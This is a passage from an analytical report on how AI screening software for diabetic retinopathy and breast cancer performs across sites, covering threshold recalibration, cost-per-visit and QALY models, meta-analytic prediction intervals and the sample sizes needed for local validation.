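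Retinal photographs carry similar signs, such as the shape of the black border around the picture. Developers can reduce the risk by including pictures both with and without disease from each camera. Schurz and colleagues show how badly an imbalance distorts a test. When they took the images of cancers from Philips machines and the images of healthy women from GE machines, all three systems seemed more accurate than they were, because Philips images scored higher whether or not cancer was present. Swapping the machines made the systems look worse.

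### What a local threshold can repair

Setting a threshold locally works well against a score shift, as the Scottish results show, but the site needs reliably graded pictures from its own cameras. These must include enough from people with disease, which can take a long time to collect where disease is rare. The site must also repeat the work whenever the pictures change. Grampian's first local threshold was out of date as soon as the machines received new software. Blum and colleagues point out that an update to the AI product can have the same effect.

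Different thresholds for different machines can confuse the people who see the scores. In Switzerland, a score of 28 was typical of a cancer on a Philips machine but well below the best threshold on a Siemens one. A radiologist who reads images from both could dismiss a cancer on a Philips image because its score would be low for a Siemens image.

Some products don't let users adjust the threshold. RetCAD gives a score, so the Greifswald researchers could move it, but IDx-DR gives only a category. A clinic using such a product has to change its images instead, for example by dilating pupils or replacing the camera.

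### Corrections that need no new grading

If only the prevalence differs between two sites, simple arithmetic can correct the scores. Suppose a score is an accurate probability of disease at the site where developers set up the software. The corrected odds at a new site are

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new site / odds of disease at the old site)

A score of 50% corresponds to odds of 1. If prevalence is 24% at the old site and 12.2% at the new one, the overall odds of disease are 0.316 and 0.139. At the new site, the corrected odds for that score are 0.139/0.316 = 0.44, a probability of about 31%. A clinic that refers anyone with at least an even chance of disease would have to raise its threshold on the original scale to about 69%.

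This correction assumes that disease looks the same in the images from both sites. It would not help with the Brazilian pairs, where the best thresholds differed even though the eyes, and so the prevalence, were the same. It also doesn't improve how well an algorithm ranks images. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect early cancer in images of the gullet, with 100 cancer-free images for every image with cancer. Several of the 11 teams ranked the images well, but PPV was low for most. At that prevalence, even a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% give a PPV of only 15%.

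Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose another method, which adjusts scores automatically after a change of scanner or software, without human grades. It matches the distribution of scores on the new pictures to the distribution on the old ones. For the ten patients above, every score had risen by 15 points, so the method would subtract 15. Some of the researchers work for the company that made Mia.

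The weakness of this method is that a real increase in disease also raises the scores. In the earlier example, the same software flagged 188 people per 1,000 at the site with less disease and 280 at the site with more. If the site with more disease adjusted its scores to match the other site's, the software would flag only 188 people per 1,000 there too. At most 71 of the 92 people no longer flagged would be false alarms, so at least 21 people with disease would go home without a referral. The method is therefore safest for a change of equipment at one site, where the patient population stays the same from one month to the next.

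Researchers can also alter the picture before the software reads it. *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation* (2025) describes a network that makes retinal photographs from different cameras look alike. To test it, the researchers photographed the same patients at an eye hospital in southern India with a portable automatic camera and a table-top one. This is a good way to test any such correction, because the correct diagnosis is the same for both pictures. Changing a photograph's style can correct its colour and brightness, but it can't recover a microaneurysm the camera never recorded.

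### More varied training and larger models

Developers can also try to make the software less sensitive to the camera by training it on pictures from many cameras, or by artificially varying the brightness and contrast of the training pictures. Costa and colleagues did not vary brightness and contrast, and suggest that doing so might have helped with undilated eyes. Training on varied images does not guarantee consistent results, however. Mia's developers had trained and tested it on images from four makers of mammography machines, including Hologic, but an upgrade to a Hologic machine still roughly tripled its recall rate.

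A newer approach is to take a large pretrained model, a network already trained on a huge collection of images, and adapt it to a medical task with fewer examples. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including retinopathy grading, breast density and chest X-rays, and tested them on images from other scanners or places. They measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging the outputs of several models also improved calibration. Methods that improved calibration on the new images often made it worse on the original ones.

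Better calibration does not necessarily change who gets flagged. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, which makes an overconfident network less certain. A score of 95% might become 80%, but no score crosses 50%, so software with a 50% threshold flags the same people as before.

Models pretrained on retinal photographs have not removed the need for local thresholds either. The table compares a version of RETFound, the best known of these models, with two general-purpose networks. All three were trained to detect referable retinopathy and tested on six outside sets of photographs, including population studies from Beijing, central India and the Urals.

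| Model | AUC | Sensitivity and specificity, original threshold | Sensitivity and specificity, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.966 | 98.0% and 84.1% | 95.4% and 90.5% |
| ViT-Small | 0.971 | 98.0% and 77.5% | 92.2% and 92.2% |
| RETFound | 0.972 | 97.9% and 77.7% | 94.3% and 91.0% |

RETFound ranked the photographs about as well as the other two. At the original threshold, it flagged more than a fifth of the people without referable disease, and refitting the threshold cut that to 9%. Like the Greifswald figures, the refitted figures slightly overstate performance because the thresholds were fitted and tested on the same photographs.

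## Why the money saved differs from site to site

The software saves a site money by clearing visits that people would otherwise have to read. The amount saved depends on how many visits it can clear there and how much the site pays those readers.

### Value per encounter at the two veterans' hospitals

Lee and colleagues calculated the saving for Seattle and Atlanta. In their scenario, the software reads every visit first and human graders then read only the visits it flags. The value per encounter is the grading cost saved, averaged over all visits:

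value per encounter = 10 minutes × grader's pay per minute × (visits not referred / all visits)

The ten minutes are the reading time mentioned earlier, and average pay comes from 2015 federal salary data. The amount saved per visit is also the most a hospital could pay per visit for the software and still break even.

The calculation covers only the three algorithms that matched the VA's graders on moderate disease or worse. The table shows the combined results for both hospitals, with 95% ranges in brackets.

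| Algorithm | Ophthalmologists as graders | Optometrists as graders |
|---|---|---|
| E | $15.14 ($12.33–17.95) | $7.74 ($6.43–9.05) |
| F | $15.35 ($12.50–18.20) | $7.85 ($6.52–9.18) |
| G (EyeArt) | $18.06 ($14.71–21.41) | $9.24 ($7.67–10.80) |

The money saved depends more on who does the grading than on which algorithm is used. Ophthalmologists earn about twice as much as optometrists, so avoiding one of their readings saves about twice as much. Algorithm G saves 19% more than E because it cleared 19% more visits. A programme with 100,000 visits a year and ophthalmologists as graders would save $1.5 million to $1.8 million.

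Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in value per encounter between Seattle and Atlanta. This is surprising because Seattle's share of ungradable visits was more than six times Atlanta's, and a human has to handle each of those visits.

### The gap that the formula predicts

The referral-rate formula gives the share of visits that need human attention, and the rest are the visits the software clears. Suppose that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% on readable visits at both hospitals, and that it refers every ungradable visit. With the rates of retinopathy given earlier for readable visits (16.4% in Seattle and 12.6% in Atlanta), the shares cleared are:

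Seattle: (1 − 0.162) × [0.164 × 0.10 + 0.836 × 0.80] = 57.4%

Atlanta: (1 − 0.025) × [0.126 × 0.10 + 0.874 × 0.80] = 69.4%

At $25 a reading, the software saves $14.35 per visit in Seattle and $17.35 in Atlanta. If Seattle had Atlanta's share of ungradable visits and nothing else changed, its saving would rise to $16.71. Picture quality therefore accounts for $2.36 of the $3.00 gap, and the difference in retinopathy accounts for the rest.

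The study's ranges are so wide that a 21% gap could easily have gone undetected. For all three algorithms, they extend 18.6% either side of the estimate for ophthalmologists and 16.9% for optometrists. Uncertainty about the algorithms would vary by algorithm and not by the graders' profession, so the ranges must come almost entirely from differences in pay between individual doctors. At 18.6% either side, Seattle's $14.35 would run from $11.68 to $17.02 and Atlanta's $17.35 from $14.12 to $20.58, so the two ranges would overlap.

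However, a higher salary makes a cleared visit worth more at both hospitals without changing how many visits the software clears, so variation in pay is the wrong measure for this comparison. With more than 13,000 visits at each hospital, the margin of error on the share cleared would be under one percentage point, compared with a predicted gap of 12 points.

The choice of visits used to calculate the value could also have hidden the gap. Lee and colleagues used the regraded sample to decide which algorithms qualified, but they do not state which visits they used to calculate the value at each hospital. Part of the regraded sample was designed to contain equal numbers of ungradable visits from Seattle and Atlanta. A calculation on those visits would have removed the main difference between the hospitals, which was how often visits were ungradable.

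The software may also have cleared many visits that it should have referred. In the regraded sample, EyeArt cleared about a third of the visits whose pictures the specialists could not read. If software did the same at both hospitals, the saving would be about $15.71 in Seattle and $17.56 in Atlanta. The gap would shrink from $3.00 to $1.85 because the software had cleared patients whose pictures were unreadable.

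### A missed case counts as a saving

The formula assigns the same value to a wrongly cleared visit as to a correctly cleared one, so software that cleared everybody would have the highest possible value per encounter, $25 in this example. Lee and colleagues guarded against this by excluding algorithms that missed too much disease, but they checked only readable pictures, and only for moderate disease or worse.

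In north-east London, EyeArt cleared 53% of the visits with readable pictures and MONA cleared 78%. At $25 a reading, EyeArt would save $13.21 per visit and MONA $19.42. But MONA cleared 3,868 visits with referable disease, and EyeArt cleared 430. Choosing MONA would save an extra $1.2 million over the 195,816 visits, or about $350 for each additional missed case. Most of those cases were mild retinopathy with maculopathy, and some would be caught at the next screening, but a health service would still have to decide whether saving $350 justifies missing each one.

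### Examinations and eye drops

Value per encounter also leaves out what happens after the reading. Patients with unreadable pictures need an examination in person, and this costs far more than a grader's ten minutes. Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025), in *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, reviewed 18 economic analyses. One of them, an American study, put the cost of an examination by an eye care provider at $172. At that price, the two hospitals compare as follows:

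| Per 1,000 visits | Seattle | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Visits cleared by the software | 574 | 694 |
| Grading cost saved, at $25 a reading | $14,350 | $17,350 |
| Visits with unreadable pictures | 162 | 25 |
| Cost of examining those patients | $27,900 | $4,300 |

In Seattle, examining the patients whose pictures are unreadable would cost almost twice as much as the software saves. VA policy is to refer these patients whoever reads the pictures, so the software adds to this cost only when it rejects more pictures than human graders would. In the Indian study described earlier, Google's system rejected the pictures of 351 more patients than the graders did, out of 4,537. At $172 an examination, the extra referrals would cost about $13 per patient screened, which is most of what algorithm E saves.

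Better pictures would save Seattle more money than better software. If dilation explained the whole difference in picture quality, which a comparison of two hospitals cannot prove, dilating drops would save money as long as they cost less than about $24 a patient. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Deep Learning and Trained Human Graders for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Srisubat, Kittrongsiri and colleagues, 2023), a Thai study, put the cost of dilation at 73 baht, a little over $2. An American clinic would pay its staff more, and each patient would wait at least 15 minutes longer. Giving drops only after a failed photograph would cost less than giving them to everyone.

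False alarms also cost more where the software refers patients directly than where graders check its flags first. In a Singaporean analysis covered by the review, screening cost $77 per patient with human graders, $66 with the software alone and $62 when graders checked the patients it flagged. The checks lowered the cost by raising specificity from 81.8% to 99.6%.

*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in a Tertiary Care Hospital* (Antaki, Hammana and colleagues, 2024) estimates some of these costs for a Montreal hospital with 5,000 diabetes patients a year. An ophthalmologist's examination cost 118 Canadian dollars per patient, and screening with CARA, a Canadian program, cost 30. In a test on 115 patients with undilated pupils, CARA gave no conclusive result for 13% and had a specificity of 66.2%. Examining the patients without a conclusive result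 would cost $76,765 a year and examining those with false positives $118,100, which reduces the estimated saving to $49 per patient.

Based on the published figures, each extra ten percentage points of results left inconclusive by poor pictures would cut the saving by about $9 per patient. The saving would fall from $49 to about $31 if a third of patients had no result, as in Greifswald. The analysis also omits the cost of examining patients whom CARA flagged correctly. Under the old system, the ophthalmologist's first examination found their disease, but with CARA they need that examination as well as the screening. Paying for these examinations, for about 1,200 patients a year, would cut the $49 saving to about $20.

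### Fixed costs and the number of patients

Lee and colleagues also left out graders' benefits and overheads, which would raise the saving, and the cost of servers and of connecting the software to the hospital's systems, which would lower it. Much of the cost of servers and connection is fixed, so a small clinic pays more per patient for these than a large one.

*Cost-effectiveness of AI for pediatric diabetic eye exams from a health system perspective* (2025) includes the fixed costs of screening at American clinics that treat children with diabetes. According to the review, each site pays $10,000 for the software, $3,000 for integration, $10,000 for support and $2,800 for space. The total of $25,800 comes to $107 per patient at a clinic with 241 patients a year and about $5 at one with 5,000. The software began to save money at 241 patients a year, according to Ophthalmology Times Europe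 (2025). It was compared with an examination by an eye care provider, so each patient screened by software avoided a large bill.

When the software replaces only a grader's reading, a site needs many more patients. To recover $25,800 a year from the savings above, Seattle would need about 1,800 visits and Atlanta about 1,500. They averaged roughly 1,700 and 1,000 a year between 2006 and 2018, so neither would have covered the cost. Seattle would have come closer, despite its worse pictures, because it screened more people. The veterans' hospitals could probably share one contract and one set of servers, which would spread the cost over many sites.

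### Models that follow patients for decades

Screening is meant to save sight, but value per encounter leaves out what the saved sight is worth. Economists estimate that worth with models that follow an imaginary group of patients for years. In the usual design, called a Markov model, each patient starts a year in one state, such as no referable disease, referable disease, treated disease or blindness. Fixed probabilities determine who moves to a worse state, who dies and who stays in the same state. The software's sensitivity and specificity determine who gets referred, and other figures determine how many of those people attend and accept treatment.

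The model adds up each strategy's costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) over all the years. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less. Dividing one strategy's extra cost by its extra QALYs gives the cost per extra QALY, which a government can compare with the most it is willing to pay.

The differences between screening strategies are usually small for the average patient. In *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, Channa, Wolf and colleagues (2023) modelled American patients over five years. They estimated 1,535 cases of vision loss per 100,000 people with software screening in the clinic and 1,625 when patients had to visit an eye care provider, a difference of about one case for every 1,100 people. Small errors in the inputs can therefore change which strategy looks better.

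### The most accurate setting and the best value in China

*Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used one algorithm and photographs of 251,535 people in a Chinese national screening programme. Graders had found referable disease in 7.44% of these people. The study varied the algorithm's thresholds to produce 1,100 pairs of sensitivity and specificity, and ran a 30-year model for each pair. Ungradable photographs counted as positive. In the model, half of the referred patients attended, and 70% of those who needed treatment accepted it.

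The table compares the most accurate setting with two others. Costs and QALYs are differences from the most accurate setting, for all 251,535 people over 30 years.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Extra cost | Extra QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest of the 14 shortlisted | 88.2% | 90.3% | −$5.5 million | −1,490 |
| Most accurate | 93.3% | 87.7% | – | – |
| Best value | 96.3% | 80.4% | $14.8 million | 839 |

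Moving from the most accurate setting to the best-value one costs about $17,700 per QALY gained, below the $30,828 limit (three times China's output per person) that Wang and colleagues set. The two settings differ because accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally. In the model, a false alarm leads to one hospital visit, while a missed case can lead to blindness and years of care.

At a prevalence of 8%, the best-value setting would find 604 more cases in one round of screening, but it would also flag 16,909 more healthy people, or 28 for each extra case. The doctors in Greifswald accepted about ten false alarms per extra case. Examinations are cheap in China, but at the American price of $172 each, examining those 28 people would cost about $4,800.

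Wang and colleagues describe six settings as cost-saving, including the cheapest one in the table. All six have a lower net benefit than the most accurate setting by their measure, which values each QALY at $30,828. The cheapest saves $5.5 million but loses health worth about $46 million, so a programme that considered only its budget would choose the wrong setting.

The best setting also depends on how much the government will pay per QALY. The last step up in sensitivity, from 95.8% to 96.3%, costs about $29,400 per QALY, just under the $30,828 limit. If the limit were one year's output per person, $10,276, the best setting would be 94.4% sensitivity and 86.3% specificity.

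Local conditions move it too:

| Population | Best sensitivity | Specificity at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| 4% with referable disease | 95.8% | 82.4% |
| 8% with referable disease | 96.3% | 80.4% |
| 12% with referable disease | 96.6% | 79.2% |
| Rural areas (5.4%) | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Urban areas (8.1%) | 96.9% | 77.5% |

Tripling the prevalence changes the best sensitivity by less than one point. The best sensitivity differs by more than two points between rural and urban areas, so prevalence can't be the main reason. In the model, rural patients have higher travel costs to the hospital, which makes each false alarm more expensive.

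Attendance limits the benefit of any algorithm setting. Across the programme, sensitivity is 93.3%, 50% of referred patients attend, and 70% of those who attend are treated, so about 33% of people with referable disease would get treatment after one round of screening. In one rural region only 33% of referred patients attended, which would lower the share treated to 22%. Raising sensitivity to 96.3% there would add less than one percentage point. The model also leaves out macular oedema, so it probably understates the benefit of finding disease.

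### Who pays for blindness in Thailand

The Thai model compares Google's software with trained graders in the national screening programme, over the lifetime of patients who start screening at 40. Srisubat and colleagues assumed a sensitivity of 95.0% for the software and 73.7% for the graders, with specificity close to 98% for both. Reading one patient's pictures cost 32 baht (about $1) with the software and 56 baht with a grader. The software therefore saves about 75 cents per patient compared with Thai graders, but $15 to $18 compared with the American ophthalmologists.

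| Lifetime, per patient | Human graders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 12.8574 | 12.8617 |
| Cost to the health service | 41,941 baht | 44,136 baht |
| Cost to society, including care by families | 163,565 baht | 163,478 baht |

The software costs the health service nearly 2,200 baht more per patient because it finds more disease to treat. The first year of treatment for macular oedema costs about 59,500 baht, as much as the software saves on reading pictures for almost 2,500 people. From the health service's perspective alone, each QALY costs about 513,000 baht, more than three times Thailand's limit of 160,000.

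When the model includes families' care for blind relatives, the software saves 87 baht per patient. Non-medical costs of blindness make up more than two-thirds of the lifetime cost to society, so preventing a few cases is enough to produce a saving. A hospital manager with a treatment budget and a finance minister could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same software saves money on the same patients.

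The model relies on some generous assumptions. It gives both methods the same share of ungradable patients, although the researchers, six of whom worked for Google, acknowledge that software may reject more in practice. It also assumes that 60% of referred patients get treatment under either method, but the software remained good value to society as long as at least 44% of its referrals led to treatment.

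The gain depends on the skill of the existing graders, which varied widely between regions in the earlier Thai study. Replacing the weakest grader with the algorithm would find far more disease, and add far more to treatment costs, than replacing the best.

### Opposite answers from two Chinese models

In Shanghai, community clinics take the photographs and ophthalmologists read them remotely. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Screening in Urban China* that screening cost $10.10 per person with human readers and $9.60 with software. Over 30 years, the software saved about $83 per person but led to slightly worse health, saving $15,217 for each QALY lost. They concluded that this saving was too small to justify the lost health.

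*Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China* found the opposite, that software saved the health system $34.86 per person and gained 0.04 QALYs. The researchers attribute the saving to cheaper grading, which cost $1.45 with software and $3.21 with an ophthalmologist.

The two models also made different assumptions about accuracy. The Shanghai model used a sensitivity of 80.5% for the software and assumed that the ophthalmologists made no mistakes. This overstates the ophthalmologists' accuracy, since even retina specialists miss cases when they grade alone. In the rural model, sensitivity was 90.8% for the software and 96% for the ophthalmologist. Lower sensitivity should normally lead to worse health, so the gain of 0.04 QALYs is hard to explain by accuracy alone.

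The Shanghai result would reverse if 7.5% more patients followed up after a referral from the software. Such an increase is plausible, given the better attendance in the Rwandan trial, but Lin and colleagues had too little evidence to include it in their main estimate.

### Eighteen analyses and their local prices

Leigh and colleagues classed 13 of the 18 analyses as favouring software, three as neutral and two as unfavourable. The evidence is less settled than this count suggests. About a third of the analyses had financial ties to companies that make the software. Most used accuracy figures from laboratory tests and gave too little attention to ungradable images. Only two, both American, allowed attendance after referral to differ between software and human grading.

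The prices in the review show why the saving in one country is a poor guide to the saving in another. Some prices cover only the reading and others cover the whole screening visit, so only prices in the same row can be compared fairly.

| Setting | With software | With human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland (2010) | $0.17 | $1.91 |
| Thailand | $1.00 | $1.70 |
| Shanghai | $9.60 | $10.10 |
| Singapore, with people checking flagged pictures | $62 | $77 |
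| Australia, compared with an optometrist | A$12.20 | A$70.55 |

The saving ranges from 50 cents in Shanghai to A$58 in Australia. Wages explain much of this difference, but the savings in the table are also measured against different alternatives. Australian patients would otherwise have seen an optometrist, while people in Scotland would have had their photographs read by a person. Where there is no screening, software has no grading cost to save, but *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* points out that its value may lie in making a programme possible.

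### When a saving carries over

A saving measured at one site applies at another only if the second site clears a similar share of visits, pays its graders about the same, screens enough people and would otherwise use the same kind of screening. The money saved also has to come from the same budget. Few pairs of sites meet all these conditions, so it is safer to estimate the saving at a new site by taking the quantities behind the original saving, such as the share of visits cleared and the number of extra examinations, and multiplying them by local prices.

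Suppose a hospital network hears that software saved $17.35 a visit in Atlanta. If its own graders are optometrists, the saving falls to about $8.90. If its pictures are also as poor as Seattle's, the saving falls further, to about $7.60. Fixed costs of $25,800 spread over 5,000 visits a year reduce it by another $5.20, leaving a little over $2 a visit.

*A pilot cost-analysis study* (Karabeg, Petrovski and colleagues, 2024) reported that EyeArt saved $143 per patient in Oslo, based on 33 women screened on one day. The researchers used the Norwegian cost of screening by an ophthalmologist ($164), but took the cost of the software ($33) from American government health programmes because Norway had not yet set a price. The difference between those two prices makes up $131 of the $143. One of the researchers worked for EyeArt's manufacturer. The result is an estimate of what Norway might save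 if it could buy the software at the American price, and does not show what a Norwegian clinic would actually pay.

Savings differ less between sites in the same programme. The three English programmes that tested EyeArt used the same protocol, and the software cleared roughly half of the visits in each. At $25 a reading, their savings would differ by only about $1 a visit, a third of the gap predicted between Seattle and Atlanta.

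The saving at a single site can also change from one year to the next. In Grampian, the breast screening software would have cleared about nine in ten women before the mammography machines were upgraded and about seven in ten afterward, at the same threshold, so a saving calculated before the upgrade would have been wrong within months.

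## Checking an algorithm at a new site

A hospital choosing screening software usually has to judge it by accuracy figures from other places. The most impressive figures come from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports on one that covers 17 studies of EyeArt and 162,695 examinations. Average sensitivity for referable disease was 95% (95% confidence interval 92% to 97%), and average specificity was 81% (74% to 87%).

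A manager might take 74% to 87% as the range of specificity to expect at the next hospital. The real range is much wider.

### The average and the next site

A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average across sites. It narrows as they add studies, even if the sites differ just as much. Staff at a new site need the prediction interval. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) describes it as the range of true effects to expect in a future study or setting.

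A rough prediction interval for EyeArt follows from its confidence interval. The calculation uses the logarithm of the odds because log odds, unlike percentages, have no limit. A specificity of 81% means odds of 81 to 19, which have a natural logarithm of 1.45. The confidence limits of 74% and 87% become 1.05 and 1.90, which are 0.85 apart. A 95% confidence interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error of the average is 0.85/3.92, or 0.22.

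If the true values at different sites have a standard deviation τ, the average of 17 studies has a standard error of about τ/√17. That makes τ about 0.22 × √17, or 0.90. The prediction interval is then

1.45 ± 2.13 × √(0.90² + 0.22²) = 1.45 ± 1.97

The multiplier is 2.13 instead of the usual 1.96 because 17 studies give only a rough estimate of τ. Converted back to percentages, the interval runs from 37% to 97%. The table also shows the same calculation for *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Approaches in Developing Countries* (2025), a meta-analysis of several products.

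| | Average specificity | Confidence interval | Rough prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt, 17 studies | 81% | 74–87% | 37–97% |
| Developing countries, 18 studies | 90% | 87–93% | 67–98% |

For every 1,000 people without referable disease, the EyeArt range means anything from 30 to 630 false alarms.

These intervals are approximate. They are too wide because they treat all the variation between studies as real differences between sites, although some of it is chance. The standard formula also has a fault that matters most when there are few studies, so *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) proposes an alternative. Noma and Schwarzer's newer method generally gives slightly wider intervals than earlier methods. The same calculation would be less reliable for sensitivity, because many studies have only a few dozen patients with disease, so chance strongly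 affects their results.

EyeArt's results in England show that the wide range is realistic. Its specificity was between 52% and 56% in the three programmes that Heydon and colleagues studied, and 60% in north-east London in 2021–22. All four figures are below the confidence interval but inside the prediction interval. The scoring explains part of the shortfall, because in England EyeArt flagged any retinopathy, but only flags for referable disease counted as correct.

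Researchers can also use meta-analyses to look for reasons that results differ. *Real-World Prospective Validation and Economic Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Ran, Ding and colleagues, 2025) pooled 47 studies. For referable disease, accuracy varied with region, dilation, image quality control, grading criteria and reference standard, among other things. In the developing-country analysis, the type of camera made a significant difference but dilation did not. That analysis used results for readable images only, which removes most of the benefit of dilation.

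Some pooled figures are hard to check. *Artificial intelligence versus manual screening for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Tahir, Ullah and colleagues, 2025) lists a sensitivity of 25% for a Singaporean system that found about 90% of referable disease. The 25% is the system's positive predictive value (3,057 correct flags out of 12,229). The paper's pooled sensitivity of 95% for dilated eyes can't have come from the table's sensitivity column, so it may still be right, but readers can't reproduce it from the table.

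### Relying on one good trial

The FDA authorised IDx-DR based on one trial at ten clinics, in which the software had to beat benchmarks of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The case for accepting such a trial is that it tested the whole procedure, including novice camera operators, a fixed threshold, retakes and dilating drops. A clinic that follows the same procedure with similar patients has good reason to expect similar results. Requiring a new accuracy study from every clinic would also delay screening in the United States, where more than a third of adults with diabetes fall behind on their eye examinations.

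However, the trial had too few cases to show how much the ten clinics differed. It included 198 people with referable disease, about 20 per clinic. If the software found 18 of 20 cases at one clinic, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity there would run from 68% to 99%.

The result also depends on clinics following the procedure. When the same product was used without drops in Greifswald, it gave no result for a third of patients. A clinic that skips the drops is using the software in a way the trial did not test.

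Many products have not been tested in even one good trial. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 100 commercial AI products for radiology, 64 of which had no peer-reviewed evidence. Eye screening has more evidence, but most of it is about accuracy. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that few trials have measured what happens to patients.

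### Testing at every site, repeatedly

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each site should test an algorithm before using it and keep testing it for as long as it is in use. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give the statistical reasons in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a good result describes one place at one time. Unlike Youssef and colleagues, they want more external validation, to measure how much performance varies.

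The performance of software that predicts outcomes from medical records can change over time. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study in which models that predicted sudden kidney damage kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the true ones. In another study, of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, models that predicted deaths in hospital worked well for more than a year and then slowly got worse. Change can also be abrupt, as in Grampian, where the recall rate jumped after a software upgrade to the mammography machines.

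Duggal's team in northern India tested eye-screening products locally by inviting five companies to run them on photographs from an inexpensive camera used without pupil-dilating drops. One company declined. Another, whose product had FDA approval, left after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The team compared the other three products on 250 people. Graders found retinopathy in 133 of the 500 eyes, while one product reported it in 446. A hospital that relied on published figures could have installed that product or the one with FDA approval.

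Even the winning algorithm had a sensitivity of only 68% for any retinopathy (confidence interval 60% to 76%). Duggal and colleagues then asked the company to add severity grades, macular oedema and referral advice, which took four months, so the installed version differed slightly from the one they had tested. In use, it detected 79% of referable disease but only 9 of 34 eyes with macular oedema.

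Small local tests can also give false reassurance. Suppose the software finds only 80% of the disease at a clinic, and the clinic tests it on 30 patients with disease. The clinic has about a one in eight chance of measuring a sensitivity of 90% or better. If 300 such clinics each ran this test, more than 30 would get a result that good.

### One large test for a whole programme

A health service can spare its clinics this work by testing products centrally on its own patients, as the north-east London evaluation did for England. That test included 24,479 visits with readable pictures and referable disease, so the margin of error on the weakest product's sensitivity was about half a percentage point. The researchers could also compare age and ethnic groups, which no clinic could do alone. When a company releases a new version, testers can run it on stored pictures without recruiting anyone.

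This works because English programmes photograph patients the same way, so a result from one is a fair guide to the others. It would tell you little about a clinic that uses a handheld camera to take one picture without dilating the pupil.

A central test also can't detect a problem that begins later at one clinic, such as a dirty lens or an operator who stops retaking bad pictures. Stored photographs become less useful when the programme replaces its cameras. The approach needs a large programme with shared rules, which the United States does not have.

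Where such a programme exists, central testing is the best choice. The expensive accuracy test is done once, and each clinic then has to check only that its images and patients resemble those in the test. Elsewhere, clinics can rely on a good trial if they copy its procedure. A clinic that departs from the procedure needs its own accuracy test or one it shares with other clinics, and the main obstacle is finding enough patients.

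### How many patients a local test needs

To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a site needs this many people with the disease:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the expected sensitivity, p, is about 90% and the margin of error is five percentage points, the check needs n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 people with the disease. A margin of 2.5 points would take four times as many. People without the disease count only towards specificity, and any screening clinic has plenty of them.

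Dividing 139 by the prevalence gives the number of people to screen. The last column assumes a clinic with 500 visits a year.

| Prevalence taken from | Disease counted | Prevalence | People to screen | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR trial | More than mild | 24% | 575 | 1.2 |
| Atlanta | Any retinopathy | 12.3% | 1,130 | 2.3 |
| Tamil Nadu, India | Severe or proliferative | 3.7% | 3,760 | 7.5 |
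| Lodi, Italy | Moderate or worse | 2.4% | 5,840 | 12 |
| Monrovia, Liberia | Referable | 0.9% | 15,140 | 30 |

These numbers hold only if every picture is readable. If a third are unreadable, as in Greifswald, the site has to screen 50% more people. A clinic that needs several years to screen enough people would probably receive a new version of the software before it finished testing the old one.

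Most published local studies have far fewer than 139 cases. Vassallo and colleagues had 25 after screening 1,051 people. In Liberia, Sam and colleagues had 11, and they estimated a sensitivity of 91%, with a confidence interval extending down to 59%. The Oslo pilot study, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, included 128 people. Its percentages imply that the software detected 26 of the 29 eyes with referable disease, which is compatible with a true sensitivity from 74% to 96%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this range suggests, because a person's two eyes tend to give the same result.

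Three specialists would also need 565 hours in total to grade the pictures from 1,130 visits, at ten minutes a visit. A site could save time by having them grade every visit the software flagged but only a quarter of those it cleared. If the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, they would grade about 450 visits. But each missed case they found would then count as four, and the margin of error on sensitivity would grow from five percentage points to nearly ten.

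### What a small clinic can check

Picture quality is much easier to monitor than sensitivity, because every patient provides information about it and nobody has to grade anything. Suppose a clinic with 42 visits a month follows the IDx-DR procedure and usually has 4% of patients ungradable, or one or two a month. Chance alone would produce six or more ungradable patients in a month about once in 13 years. If staff stopped using drops and the rate rose to Seattle's 16.2%, the clinic would see six or more in about seven months out of ten, so it would probably notice within two months. In that time, at Atlanta's prevalence, it would see about ten patients with retinopathy, which is far too few to measure sensitivity.

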